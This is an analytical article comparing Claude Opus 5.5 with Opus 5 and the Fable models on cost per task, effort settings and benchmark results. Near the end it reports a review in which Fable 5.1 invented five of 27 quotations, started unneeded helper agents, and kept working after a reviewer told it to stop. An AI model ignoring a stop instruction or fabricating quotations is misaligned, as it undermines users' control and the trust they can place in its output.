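The effort setting also affects cost more with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. Going from medium to max multiplies the cost of Opus 5 by 2.7 and that of Opus 5.5 by 4.5 to 5. The saving disappears somewhere between those settings. A company that ran Opus 5 at high and switches to Opus 5.5 at max, perhaps because the best benchmark scores come from that setting, pays 66% more per task.

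Customers who ran Opus 5 at max could still save the most. If they are satisfied with the quality they had, they can move to Opus 5.5 at medium and pay nearly 80% less. The scores are averages over ten evaluations, though, so some of these customers' tasks may need the higher setting.

Opus 5 also cost more at max than its predecessor. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured $2.03 per task for Opus 5 at max and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, a 13% increase at the same list prices. It noted that Opus 5 could beat Opus 4.8 for less money at high and xhigh. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that Sonnet 5 at max used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6. Each new model seems to think more than the one before when its thinking is unlimited.

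List prices don't predict the cost per task well. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has the same input and output prices as Opus 5.5, and its cache reads cost twice as much. Yet at its max setting, Sol costs $1.99 per task, a third of what Opus 5.5 costs at max, because it writes only 29,000 tokens per task. It also scores 11 points lower. Opus 5.5 at medium would beat it on both score and cost if the second-hand result is right.

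### Is it 2% more or 20% more?

Opus 5.5 at max costs 2% more per task than Opus 5 at max, but 20% more for the whole run. The two figures differ because of the weighting.

Suppose an index gives equal weight to two evaluations, one with 1,000 short questions and the other with 100 long agent jobs. A new model raises the cost per question from $1.00 to $1.30 and lowers the cost per job from $10.00 to $9.50. The cost of the whole run rises 12.5%, from $2,000 to $2,250, but the weighted cost per task falls about 2%, from $5.50 to $5.40.

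Opus 5.5's extra cost must therefore come mostly from evaluations that have many tasks relative to their weight, which are probably the ones with short questions. Long agent jobs may well have become cheaper, even at the max setting.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June, it divided the total cost by the number of tasks. By that method the increase at max would be 20%. The weighted figure is better for comparing cost with the index score, since both use the same weights. The 20% figure is more relevant to a customer whose work is mainly short, hard questions.

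### Later versions of the index

The cost per task also depends on the version of the index. Artificial Analysis later reported $11.82 per task for Opus 5 at max, apparently on version 5, with a score of 44. The same model had cost $2.03 in July and $5.86 on version 4.3.2, at the same token prices but with different tests.

Comparing figures from different versions of the test is misleading. Opus 5.5's $5.98 is about half of $11.82 and nearly three times $2.03, but neither comparison shows anything about the two models. Opus 5's score also fell from 51 to 44 between versions, although the model hadn't become worse.

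### What did customers' own bills show?

The developer suwa_nobu ran two small jobs three times on each model in Claude Code on September 25. In one, the model read a 25.5-kilobyte Python file and counted its functions, answering in 93 tokens. In the other, it wrote a list of 80 lines, about 1,800 tokens long.

| Job | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting functions, first run | $0.650 | $0.495 | 24% |
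| Counting functions, later runs | $0.073 | $0.030 | 59% |
| Writing the list | – | – | 32% |

The first run stored about 60,000 tokens in the cache and read about 80,000 from it. The later runs read about 140,000 and stored none. The file can only have been a small part of these tokens. Most of the rest was presumably Claude Code's own instructions and tool descriptions, so even a trivial question in a fresh session cost about 50 cents on the cheaper model.

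The bills for the counting job match list prices almost to the cent, with cache writes charged at the one-hour rate and both models using the same number of tokens. The job therefore confirms the price cuts but doesn't test whether Opus 5.5 needs fewer tokens, because a 93-token answer leaves little room to use fewer.

It does show how the saving grows over a session. The first run and two repeats together cost 30% less on Opus 5.5. At the same rates, the total saving would reach 40% after eight repeats. Someone who opens a new session for each small question would save about 24%.

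The early tester's audit of 200,000 lines of code showed a much larger saving, but Vonk points out that Anthropic chose this example, as it did its benchmarks. It's also a single case, and the 60% drop in tokens is far outside the company's estimate for typical work.

In the audit, the time fell by a factor of more than six but the tokens by a factor of only 2.5, so a customer's bill would probably shrink less than the waiting time.

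### Customers who ran Opus 5 without thinking

Software that turned thinking off on Opus 5 will stop working with Opus 5.5 until someone updates it, so companies that use it will notice the change before they get a bill. According to Vonk, a request that doesn't mention thinking still works, and the model thinks at the default effort.

How much thinking can such a company afford before the new model costs more than the old one? For a request with no cache, the limit is

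thinking tokens = input ÷ 20 + answer ÷ 4

If the model extracts 200 tokens of data from a 2,000-token form, it can use up to 100 + 50 = 150 tokens of thinking, or a little over 110 words, before the job costs more than it did on Opus 5 with thinking off. Cached instructions raise that limit because reading them got much cheaper. With 5,000 tokens of them, the limit goes up by 75 tokens.

A smaller model may avoid the problem. Claude Platform Docs' *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists thinking as "always on" for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but not for Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. But Haiku's very low prices apply only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and longer prompts are charged at five times those prices.

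### Customers coming from older models

Customers moving from Opus 4.6 or 4.5 will usually save less than those moving from Opus 5, because the newer tokenizer produces more tokens. According to the Claude Platform Docs, all models from Claude 4.7 onwards use it, and the increase is about 30% compared with Haiku 4.5.

With 30% more tokens at a 20% lower price, the same text costs 4% more (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). Cache reads still get 48% cheaper, rather than 60%. If cache reads were a third of the old bill, this customer would save 13% at the new prices, compared with 33% for someone coming from Opus 5. The saving would reach 40% only if cache reads were about 85% of the old bill. A change in how much the models think or how many steps they take could raise or lower these figures.

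Token counts from before and after such a switch aren't comparable either, so it's safer to compare dollars per finished task. A company whose usage rises by 30% might conclude that the new model is wordier, even though the text hasn't changed.

Customers moving from Opus 4.1 don't have this problem, because its list prices were much higher. Even with 30% more tokens, the same text costs them about 65% less on Opus 5.5.

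### How to test the claim

A company can't learn much by comparing its invoices from before and after the switch. Vonk expects people to run more tasks as each one gets cheaper, so that the total bill probably won't shrink. A fair test looks at individual tasks:

1. Collect about 50 recent tasks, with short and long ones in their usual proportions. Decide in advance what counts as an acceptable result for each.
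2. Choose both models by their full names. In Claude Code, the short name "opus" already led to Opus 5.5 on most platforms two days after the release, as Digital Matters noted.
3. Set the effort explicitly. Opus 5 at high against Opus 5.5 at medium tests Anthropic's claim. Running both at medium as well shows how much of the saving comes from the setting.
4. Give each task to both models with the same instructions and tools, starting from an empty cache or, if that's how the work normally runs, from a full one. In suwa_nobu's test, the first run on Opus 5.5 cost about 17 times as much as a repeat, so a mistake here could swamp everything else.
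5. Repeat each task at least three times if the budget allows it, because an agent can take a different route each time.
6. Add up the cost of all four kinds of tokens, including failed attempts and retries, and divide by the number of accepted results.

The last step matters because a cheap failure isn't a saving. Here is an invented result for 50 tasks, each run once:

| Model and effort | Total cost | Accepted | Cost per task | Cost per accepted result |
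|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, high | $60 | 40 | $1.20 | $1.50 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | $40 | 42 | $0.80 | $0.95 |
| Opus 5.5, low | $28 | 28 | $0.56 | $1.00 |

Low effort costs the least per task, but medium effort costs slightly less per accepted result. The difference between 40 and 42 accepted results could easily be luck with so few tasks. The costs also need checking, since two or three very long jobs can account for most of the total.

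Someone also has to check the results. If each check costs $2 in staff time, the cost per accepted result rises to $4.00 on Opus 5, $3.33 on Opus 5.5 at medium effort and $4.57 at low effort. Medium effort then saves 17% compared with Opus 5, and low effort becomes the most expensive of the three.

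## Does Opus 5.5 match Fable 5.1 on most work?

At max effort, Opus 5.5 does at least as well as Fable 5.1 on most published tests and is clearly ahead on some. At medium effort, its default, it may be slightly behind. Most of Anthropic's benchmark scores come from max effort, while the 40% saving applies to default settings, so customers may not get those scores and that saving at the same time.

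### What exactly is the claim?

Anthropic's announcement puts Opus 5.5 at the level of Fable 5.1 "on most work". The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the technical report Anthropic released with the model, is slightly more cautious. It finds that the model matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on "many evaluations", which may not be a majority of them, and performance on evaluations can differ from performance on customers' work.

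Some press coverage made a stronger claim than Anthropic did. Franzen wrote that Opus 5.5's benchmark results "largely exceed" those of Fable 5.1, and 凤凰网 called Fable 5.1 outdated three weeks after its release. The Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 5.5, Says Delivers Performance Comparable To Fable 5.1* (2026), kept close to Anthropic's wording.

### The launch benchmarks

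These are the main tests from the launch, with the conditions for Opus 5.5:

| Test | What it asks the model to do | Conditions for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish programming and computing jobs by typing commands | xhigh effort |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Do scientific work in the same way | max effort |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | Write software as an agent | max effort |
| CursorBench 4.0 | Complete coding tasks | max effort |
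| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Produce realistic professional work | max effort |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business processes in online software | run by Zapier, no fallback |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard questions from many academic fields | max effort |

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has the most striking result. Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, Fable 5.1 55.8% and Opus 5 52.3%.

凤凰网 counted which model led each of the first six comparable rows of Anthropic's table. Opus 5.5 led four, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led two and Fable 5.1 led none, so Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on at least four of the six. Fable 5.1 could still have beaten Opus 5.5 on the two rows that Astra led.

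AutomationBench may not help compare Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's product page gives the sources of the scores for Opus 5, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't mention a score for Fable 5.1.

The launch tests also focus heavily on coding and agents, but customers use these models for much else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a broader range of capability results, under 18 headings that include long documents, healthcare, the life sciences and languages other than English. A model could lead on most of the launch tests and still trail in several of these areas.

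Comparing scores from the two launches isn't a safe way to fill the gaps, because the benchmark versions can differ. For example, the CursorBench results in Fable 5.1's system card are from version 3.2.0, while those in Opus 5.5's launch are from version 4.0.

### Could the Terminal-Bench lead be luck?

Opus 5.5 probably does not match Fable 5.1 on most work. Anthropic gives a standard error of 2.6 points for Opus 5.5's score and 1.6 to 2 points for the other Claude models' scores. The standard error measures how much a score tends to vary by chance, and a true score usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one.

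To compare two scores, square their standard errors, add them and take the square root. With the larger figure for Fable 5.1, that gives

√(2.6² + 2²) ≈ 3.3 points

The lead over Fable 5.1 is 10.6 points, a little over three times as large, so the true lead is probably somewhere between 4 and 17 points. (This treats the two results as independent. The models did the same tasks, so the real uncertainty could be somewhat different.)

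Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 is much less certain. It is 3.5 points, with a standard error of up to 2.8, so the two could easily be equal on this test.

Anthropic reports Opus 5.5's result at xhigh because that was the model's highest score, which gives it a small advantage. If max and xhigh were equally good, picking the better of two noisy results would add about 1.5 points on average, which would still leave a lead of 9 points.

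Anthropic also checked its setup against the public leaderboard. Opus 5 scores 51.8% on the leaderboard and scored 52.3% in Anthropic's own run, which is close enough to suggest that the setup didn't inflate the Claude scores in general.

Terminal-Bench-Science is less precise. Each model's score has a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points, so two scores would have to differ by roughly 10 to 14 points for the gap to be clear.

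### What happens when a safeguard blocks a task?

Opus 5.5 was tested with its safeguards on, as they are for customers. When the safeguards blocked a task, Opus 4.8 finished it if it was in cybersecurity, and Opus 5 finished it if it was in biology or the development of advanced language models. Anthropic says this probably lowered Opus 5.5's scores.

Safeguards could lower the score by a couple of points. Suppose Opus 5.5 would solve 66% of Terminal-Bench tasks without safeguards, but the safeguards block one task in twenty. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists Opus 4.8 at 23.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If Opus 4.8 solved the blocked tasks at that rate, the combined score would fall by about 2 points. If the blocked tasks counted as failures, it would fall by 3.3 points.

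Zapier, a company that makes automation software, did count them as failures on AutomationBench, because it ran the test without fallback models. This makes Opus 5.5's score lower than what a customer using fallback models would get.

Most of these conditions put Opus 5.5 at a disadvantage, so they don't explain its lead. The effort level is an exception and favours it, because customers get medium by default.

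### The quarterly-report test

Anthropic also tested the models on quarterly reports. Sixteen of the 18 reports from Opus 5.5 passed, but none from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 did.

This looks much more dramatic than the benchmark results. If the 18 reports are a fair sample, Opus 5.5's true pass rate is probably between about 67% and 97%. The sample is small, but even 67% is far above zero.

However, a pass mark can turn a moderate difference in quality into a much larger difference in pass rates. Suppose a report contains 30 figures and passes only if all of them are right. A model that gets each figure right 99.6% of the time would pass 89% of its reports, the same rate as Opus 5.5. A model that gets each figure right 90% of the time would pass only 4%, and it would fail 18 reports in a row nearly half the time. Its reports would contain an average of three wrong figures each, which is a real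 problem, but the model could still be useful.

The test is good evidence that Opus 5.5 can meet a standard for finished work that the other two models missed, but weaker evidence of how far short they fell. The result may also depend on one habit, such as checking every number before handing in the report, which would matter less in other kinds of work.

For a finance team, though, pass or fail may be the right measure, because the model saves little time if one mistake means someone has to recheck the whole report.

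Anthropic's announcement also describes a test in which models had to cut the loading time of every page of a web app. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements and changed how the app behaved. The test supports the claim that Opus 5.5 improves on Opus 5, but it doesn't compare Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1.

### Anthropic's caveat

Anthropic warns that, in its own use, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is narrower than the benchmark scores suggest. This explains why it claimed only that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work, when it could have taken the scores at face value and claimed that the new model was better.

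The caveat deserves more weight than another benchmark result would. Anthropic's staff have presumably used both models on a wide range of real tasks, and on launch day the company had a strong incentive to make Opus 5.5 look good. It also had a reason to favor Fable 5.1, which it was still selling at two and a half times the token price, but that doesn't make the caveat implausible.

Benchmarks can exaggerate a lead because they rely on tasks with checkable results. A test can measure whether a program works, but it can't as easily measure whether the model interpreted a vague request correctly, chose a sensible approach or asked questions when it needed to. If Opus 5.5 improved most on work that is easy to check, its scores would improve more than its performance in ordinary use.

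### Sonnet 5.5 and the limits of one benchmark

Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model at half the token price of Opus 5.5, has a reported score of 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is 4.2 points above Opus 5.5 and nearly 15 above Fable 5.1. Judged by this benchmark alone, the cheapest of the three models would be the best.

The comparison is fair only if the models ran with the same tools and limits. Both scores are for version 4.0, but other settings can matter a lot. The previous model, Sonnet 5, scored only 12.4% at max effort on the leaderboard that Snorkel AI shows. Terminal-Bench's makers reported that Sonnet 5's running time varied widely and that they hadn't turned on a setting that allows longer output. Some of the large rise from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 could therefore come from the test conditions.

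Even under identical conditions, Sonnet 5.5's 4.2-point lead wouldn't show that it is better than Opus 5.5. If both scores have a standard error of 2.6 points, two equally good models would differ by 4.2 points or more about a quarter of the time. Sonnet 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1 is too large to explain by chance, but it covers only one kind of work.

The makers also change the test between versions. For version 4.0, they fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. They removed two because all the latest models solved them in five out of five tries, two because their solutions were public, and two because models refused to do them. A model's score can therefore change between versions even if the model stays the same.

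### Outside rankings

Three outside rankings put Opus 5.5 above Fable 5.1, by varying amounts. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) ran an older version of the terminal test, with the same agent software for every model. Valletta Software's *Best LLM for Coding* reports scores for Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index. It also reports scores for all three newer models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI.

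| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 87.6% | 58 | 167.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 83.1% | 56 | 165.2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 53 | 164.8 |
| Opus 5 | 84.6% | 51 | – |

Opus 5.5 is first in every column of the table, which is another reason not to give much weight to Sonnet 5.5's 70.6%. Sonnet 5.5 is ahead of Fable 5.1 on both indexes but behind both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

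The Vals AI percentages all fit a total of 267 attempts per model, which could be 89 tasks with three attempts each. If so, Opus 5.5 succeeded 234 times, Fable 5.1 227 times and Opus 5 226 times. Opus 5.5's lead of seven over Fable 5.1 could easily be luck, and Fable 5.1's lead of one over Opus 5 is too small to mean anything.

Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 by only 2.6 points on version 2.1, compared with 10.6 on version 4.0, because the older test has become too easy to separate strong models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 81.3% on version 2.1, about 6 points behind Opus 5.5. On version 4.0 it scores 19.1%, about 47 points behind, though with different agent software. So Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 do about equally well on moderately hard jobs, and Opus 5.5 does better on the hardest ones.

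The Artificial Analysis result is useful because the firm ran the tests itself. But four of its ten evaluations are versions of tests from Anthropic's launch (Terminal-Bench 4.0, GDPval-AA, AutomationBench and Humanity's Last Exam). The result is therefore a better check on Anthropic's measurements than on its choice of tests. Epoch's index is broader, but a 2.5-point lead is hard to interpret without an error margin.

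Maier (2026) complains in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that no one outside Anthropic can check the launch page's comparisons. That is fair for the quarterly-report test and the stories from early testers. It's less true of the benchmarks, since outside firms have run both models and ranked them in the same order.

### What did users notice?

There is less evidence from users than from benchmarks, and much of it compares one of the two models with something else.

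Anthropic's announcement reports that one early tester had several Claude models build a game from a single prompt, and that Opus 5.5's game scored highest for graphics and polish. Another tester used Opus 5.5 to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. Anthropic picked both examples, and the second doesn't compare Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1.

Parrott and Shipper (2026) tested Fable 5.1 for about a week for *Vibe Check*, a review in the online publication Every. They called it the strongest coding model they had used. It could work for days on problems that Fable 5 had failed to solve, and its explanations were in plainer language than Opus 5's. In Every's Slack assistant, it got results comparable to Opus 5's with less than half the tokens.

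The review predates Opus 5.5, but it shows how much benchmarks can miss. Fable 5.1 was only two points ahead of Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis index and level with it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, yet the reviewers found it a much better model to work with. Equal scores for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 therefore don't guarantee that users will find them equally good.

The same review also found plenty of faults in Fable 5.1:

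- When the reviewers asked for 1,000 words, it wrote 1,288.
- When they asked for eight to 12 quotations, it collected 43.
- Five of 27 quotations weren't in the source.
- At the highest effort setting, it started helper agents it didn't need and carried on working after one of the reviewers told it to stop and explain.

Work at "the level of Fable 5.1" can therefore still contain errors. An error rate of five in 27 quotations would be unacceptable in research or journalism unless someone checked every quotation.

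Maier writes that users also complained about Opus 5 within a week of its release, saying that it buried answers in explanation and rewrote large parts of a codebase to fix small bugs. Some found that it created more review work than it saved. Its good benchmark scores in July hadn't shown these problems.

Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 communicates more clearly, stays within the scope of a request and finds the cause of a bug before changing anything. If so, Opus 5.5 would have much of what the reviewers preferred about Fable 5.1. Customers would need to try both models on their own work to confirm Anthropic's description.

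Opus 5.5 compares less well with the current Fable, version 5.2, at least in one specialised test. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports on 55 tasks in building interactive 3D scenes. Opus 5.5 was rated 1,202, two points below Sonnet 5.5 and 69 below Fable 5.2. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point gap means Fable 5.2 would win about 60% of direct comparisons. Anthropic's September claim was about Fable 5.1 and doesn't apply to Fable 5.2.

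### Which setting matches Fable 5.1?

On the Artificial Analysis index, the best available comparison, Opus 5.5 scores 58 at max effort and Fable 5.1 scores 53. Digital Matters reported that Opus 5.5 scored about 51 at medium effort, so a customer who leaves it at medium may get slightly less than Fable 5.1's best work.

Fable 5.1's score is probably also from max effort, which would make this comparison a little unfair to Opus 5.5. Parrott and Shipper report that Fable 5.1 defaults to high effort in Claude Code and medium in Anthropic's chat app. Opus 5 scores three points lower on the index at high effort than at max. If Fable 5.1 drops by the same amount, it scores about 50 at high, and the two models are roughly equal at their default settings for coding.

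Raising the effort one level, from medium to high, would probably be enough to match the 53. With Opus 5, that step gives half of the total improvement from medium to max. If the same is true of Opus 5.5, it would score about 54 or 55 at high. This estimate fits Valletta Software's report that Opus 5.5 holds three of the index's top six places, at different effort levels.

These are rough estimates from a single index. Anthropic's published evidence doesn't help refine them, because its case for medium effort compares Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 rather than Fable 5.1. Parrott and Shipper's experience suggests that the right effort level also depends on the job. One of Fable 5.1's testers was happy with its coding at low, medium and high, but it did best in the writing tests at high and xhigh.

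For much everyday work, the difference between the two models may hardly matter. In the Vals AI test, Opus 5.5 succeeded on 88% of attempts and Fable 5.1 on 85%, so both must have succeeded on at least 73%, even if they never failed on the same ones. Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work is easiest to believe if it means that both models can do most work, which is probably true even at medium effort.

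The stronger claim is that Opus 5.5 can replace Fable 5.1 on hard jobs too. There is good evidence for this in coding and in the professional work that the benchmarks cover, but it comes from xhigh and max effort. Anthropic hasn't shown both this performance and the 40% saving at the same effort setting, and Artificial Analysis found no saving at max in its test.

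## When does the model with dearer tokens finish a task for less?

A model with more expensive tokens is cheaper per task only if it uses far fewer tokens or needs far fewer attempts. Fable 5.1 probably wasn't cheaper per task than Opus 5.5 on most work in September. Fable 5.2, which has lower prices than Fable 5.1, was cheaper than Opus 5.5 on one hard coding test at one effort setting.

### The break-even point

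The long coding job from the section on the 40% saving, which consists mostly of cache reads, costs $4.70 on Opus 5.5. This is what the same tokens cost on the two Fable models, using the Fable 5.2 prices that Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, lists:

| | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | $1.00 | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| Cache writes | $1.50 | $3.75 | $3.00 |
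| Input | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Output | $2.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Total | $4.70 | $10.50 | $8.40 |

Fable 5.1 costs less than Opus 5.5 on a task if it uses less than about 45% as many tokens (4.70 ÷ 10.50). For Fable 5.2, the threshold is about 56% (4.70 ÷ 8.40).

To cost less, a Fable model has to finish the job in fewer steps, which reduces every kind of token. Thinking less reduces only output tokens, and that wouldn't save enough. Fable 5.2 would have to cut its output by more than 90% to save the $3.70 difference. Fable 5.1 couldn't save its $5.80 difference even if it wrote nothing, because its output costs only $5.00.

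How many fewer depends on the length of the job. For the invented agent from the first section, the limits are:

| Job on Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 is cheaper if it needs at most | Fable 5.2 is cheaper if it needs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, $0.60 | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| 100 steps, $9.82 | 62 steps | 74 steps |

Few models could do a ten-step job in four steps, but finishing a hundred-step job in 74 is much more plausible. Cache reads make up about half the cost of the hundred-step job on Opus 5.5, and their price is the same on Fable 5.2.

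### Counting failed attempts

Fable can also make up for its prices by failing less often. If a customer repeats a task until the result is acceptable, the expected cost is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. Fable is then cheaper when

price ratio × token ratio < success ratio

The price ratio is the cost of the same tokens on Fable divided by their cost on Opus 5.5. For the long coding job, it is 2.2 for Fable 5.1 and 1.8 for Fable 5.2. The token ratio is Fable's token use divided by Opus 5.5's, and the success ratio is Fable's success rate divided by Opus 5.5's.

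If Fable 5.2 uses 25% fewer tokens, the left side is about 1.34. If Opus 5.5 succeeds 60% of the time, Fable 5.2 then has to succeed just over 80% of the time to finish tasks for less. Neither the token savings nor the higher success rate would be enough alone, but together they roughly cancel the higher price.

If both models use the same number of tokens, Fable 5.2 costs more per accepted result than Opus 5.5 whenever Opus 5.5 succeeds in more than 56% of attempts, even if Fable 5.2 never fails. For Fable 5.1, the threshold is 45%. Opus 5.5 is well above both thresholds on moderately hard work, such as the older Terminal-Bench test, where it succeeded 88% of the time.

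The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But a model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again, so retries on a few hard tasks can cost a lot. Franzen suggests Fable for such tasks, for example a bug that remains after several rounds of diagnosis.

Counting staff time also favors the more expensive model. If checking each attempt at the long coding job takes $20 of staff time, an attempt costs $24.70 with Opus 5.5 and $28.40 with Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 then only has to succeed 15% more often to break even, for example 92% of the time against 80% for Opus 5.5.

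### The HAProxy port

The clearest direct comparison between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, as Vonk reports it. In an internal test, each model translated HAProxy, a program that distributes internet traffic among servers, from the programming language C to Rust. Opus 5.5 took 9.5 hours, compared with 12 for Fable 5.1, and cost 51% less.

The difference in prices alone could explain that saving. With equal token counts, Opus 5.5 costs 51% less than Fable 5.1 when cache reads make up about 22% of the Fable 5.1 bill. Their share may well have been larger in a job this long. If it was 36%, as for the hundred-step agent, prices would account for a 45% saving, and Opus 5.5 must have used about 10% fewer tokens to save the rest. In either case, Fable 5.1 did not come close to the reduction in tokens it needed to cost less than Opus 5.5.

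This is one example, and the vendor chose it. Vonk doesn't mention how good the two translations were, and a cheaper translation with more bugs could cost more in the end.

### What did Fable 5.1 cost in broader tests?

When Fable 5.1 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost $3.76 per task at max effort on the then-current version of its Intelligence Index. That was 20% more than Fable 5, despite the 75% cut in the price of cache reads, because the new model used about 1.7 times as many output tokens.

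Anthropic had claimed in its system card for Fable 5.1 that the new model matched or exceeded Fable 5 at roughly half the cost per task on agentic coding benchmarks. That claim and Artificial Analysis's seemingly opposite result can both be true. Artificial Analysis compared the two models at the max setting, where Fable 5.1 scored four points higher. A customer who only wants to match Fable 5 can use a lower setting.

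The firm's figures are also consistent with the 55% threshold. It estimated that the price cut saved about $1.40 per task. The cut saves 75 cents per million tokens of cache reads, so each task used nearly 1.9 million of those tokens, which still cost about 47 cents. The other $3.29 was spent on tokens that are 60% cheaper on Opus 5.5. All the same tokens would have cost about $1.69 on Opus 5.5, which is 55% less, as in the invented coding job.

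Artificial Analysis also measured Fable 5.1 on the harder version 5 of the index. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cost of $4.47 per task at low effort and $10.85 at xhigh, and says that costs vary by a factor of up to 2.9 between settings, so max must cost about $13. Max scores 49, one point less than xhigh.

Neither set of results includes Opus 5.5, but both can be compared with Opus 5:

| Version of the index | Fable 5.1, xhigh | Fable 5.1, max | Opus 5, max |
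|---|---|---|---|
| In use on September 1 | $2.72 | $3.76 | $2.34 |
| Version 5 | $10.85 | about $13 | $11.82 |

On the earlier version, Fable 5.1 at xhigh cost 16% more than Opus 5 at max and scored two points higher. On version 5, Fable 5.1 cost 8% less and scored six points higher, although its input, output and cache writes were twice as expensive as Opus 5's. One likely reason is that version 5 has more long agent jobs. These give a stronger model more chances to save steps, and Fable 5.1's cache reads cost half as much as Opus 5's.

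Opus 5.5 is much harder to undercut. Only version 4.3.2 has a cost for it in this comparison. On that version, Opus 5 at max cost $5.86 per task. If Fable 5.1 at xhigh cost between 8% less and 16% more than that, as it did on the other two versions, it would have cost roughly $5.40 to $6.80. At max, Opus 5.5 cost $5.98 and scored higher than Fable 5.1. At medium, it reportedly cost under $1.50 and scored slightly lower than Fable 5.1.

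A customer who wanted Fable 5.1's level of work would therefore probably have paid much less with Opus 5.5 at medium or high. The estimate is rough because the ratio between two models can change with the tests, but the gap is large.

### FrontierCode 2.0

The best evidence for the model with more expensive tokens comes from FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's test of whether a model's change to a real open-source project is good enough to be accepted. Franzen and Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2*, report the costs for Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the score for Opus 5.5.

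| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | close to Opus 5.5's | $6.72 |
| Fable 5.2, xhigh | 49.1% | $14.19 |
| Fable 5.2, max | 45.7% | $44.70 |
| Opus 5.5, max | 45.5% | $12.82 |

Fable 5.2 at high effort cost 48% less than Opus 5.5 at max effort for a nearly identical score. Fable's cache reads cost the same as Opus's and its other tokens cost twice as much, so it must have used far fewer tokens. If the mix of tokens was the same as in the long coding job, Fable would have used about 71% fewer. It needed to use only 44% fewer to match Opus's cost.

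The result depends heavily on the effort setting. At xhigh, Fable 5.2 cost 11% more than Opus 5.5 at max and scored 3.6 points higher. At max, it cost about three and a half times as much as Opus 5.5 for practically the same score. Between xhigh and max, Fable 5.2's cost more than tripled and its score fell by 3.4 points. The drop could be luck, since there is no error margin, but there is no sign that the extra $30 per task improved the score. Aleinikov advises customers to start testing Fable 5.2 at high, not max.

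Xhigh may still be worth paying for. It costs $7.47 more per task than high and scores between three and four points higher. If the score is the percentage of changes good enough to accept, each additional accepted change costs about $200, which is expensive for a routine fix but not for one that would otherwise take an engineer most of a day.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Opus 5.5, because it sets Fable 5.2's cheapest result in the table against Opus 5.5's most expensive setting. Opus 5.5 is especially inefficient at max, where it cost 4.5 to 5 times as much as at medium on the Artificial Analysis index. Fable 5.2's advantage would disappear if Opus 5.5 could get nearly the same FrontierCode score at high or xhigh for less than $6.72. That is about half of what it cost at max, so it is possible, but the score might fall too.

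The costs come from Anthropic's own system card, so this evidence has the same weakness as the HAProxy port. When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September, it published an example in which Opus was cheaper, and its results for the November launch of Fable 5.2 included one in which Fable was cheaper. FrontierCode is the stronger evidence because it averages many tasks, but it covers only one kind of work.

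It also provides little information about Fable 5.1, which scored 32.4% on the same test at xhigh. To match Opus 5.5's cost per accepted change, Fable 5.1 would have had to average no more than about $9.13 per task, and many more of its changes than Opus 5.5's would still have failed.

### Using Fable as an adviser

Customers can also combine models on one job. Franzen describes a setup where a cheaper model does the work and calls Fable when it gets stuck. The customer then pays Fable's prices only for the tokens Fable reads and writes.

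Suppose Opus 5.5 does the long coding job and asks Fable 5.2 for help three times. Each time, Fable reads a 60,000-token summary of the problem with the relevant code, and produces 3,000 tokens of thinking and advice. Without a cache, each consultation costs 48 cents for input and 12 cents for output. This is how the arrangement compares with using either model alone:

| Arrangement | Cost of one attempt |
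|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 alone | $4.70 |
| Opus 5.5 with three consultations | $6.50 |
| Fable 5.2 alone | $8.40 |

The advice costs $1.80. If it only helps Opus 5.5 work faster, Opus 5.5 must use 38% fewer tokens to cover that cost. If it only prevents failures, the success rate must rise by a factor of 1.38, for example from 60% to 83%. The arrangement can be less reliable than Fable 5.2 alone and still cost less per accepted result. If Fable succeeds 90% of the time, the arrangement must succeed at least 70% of the time.

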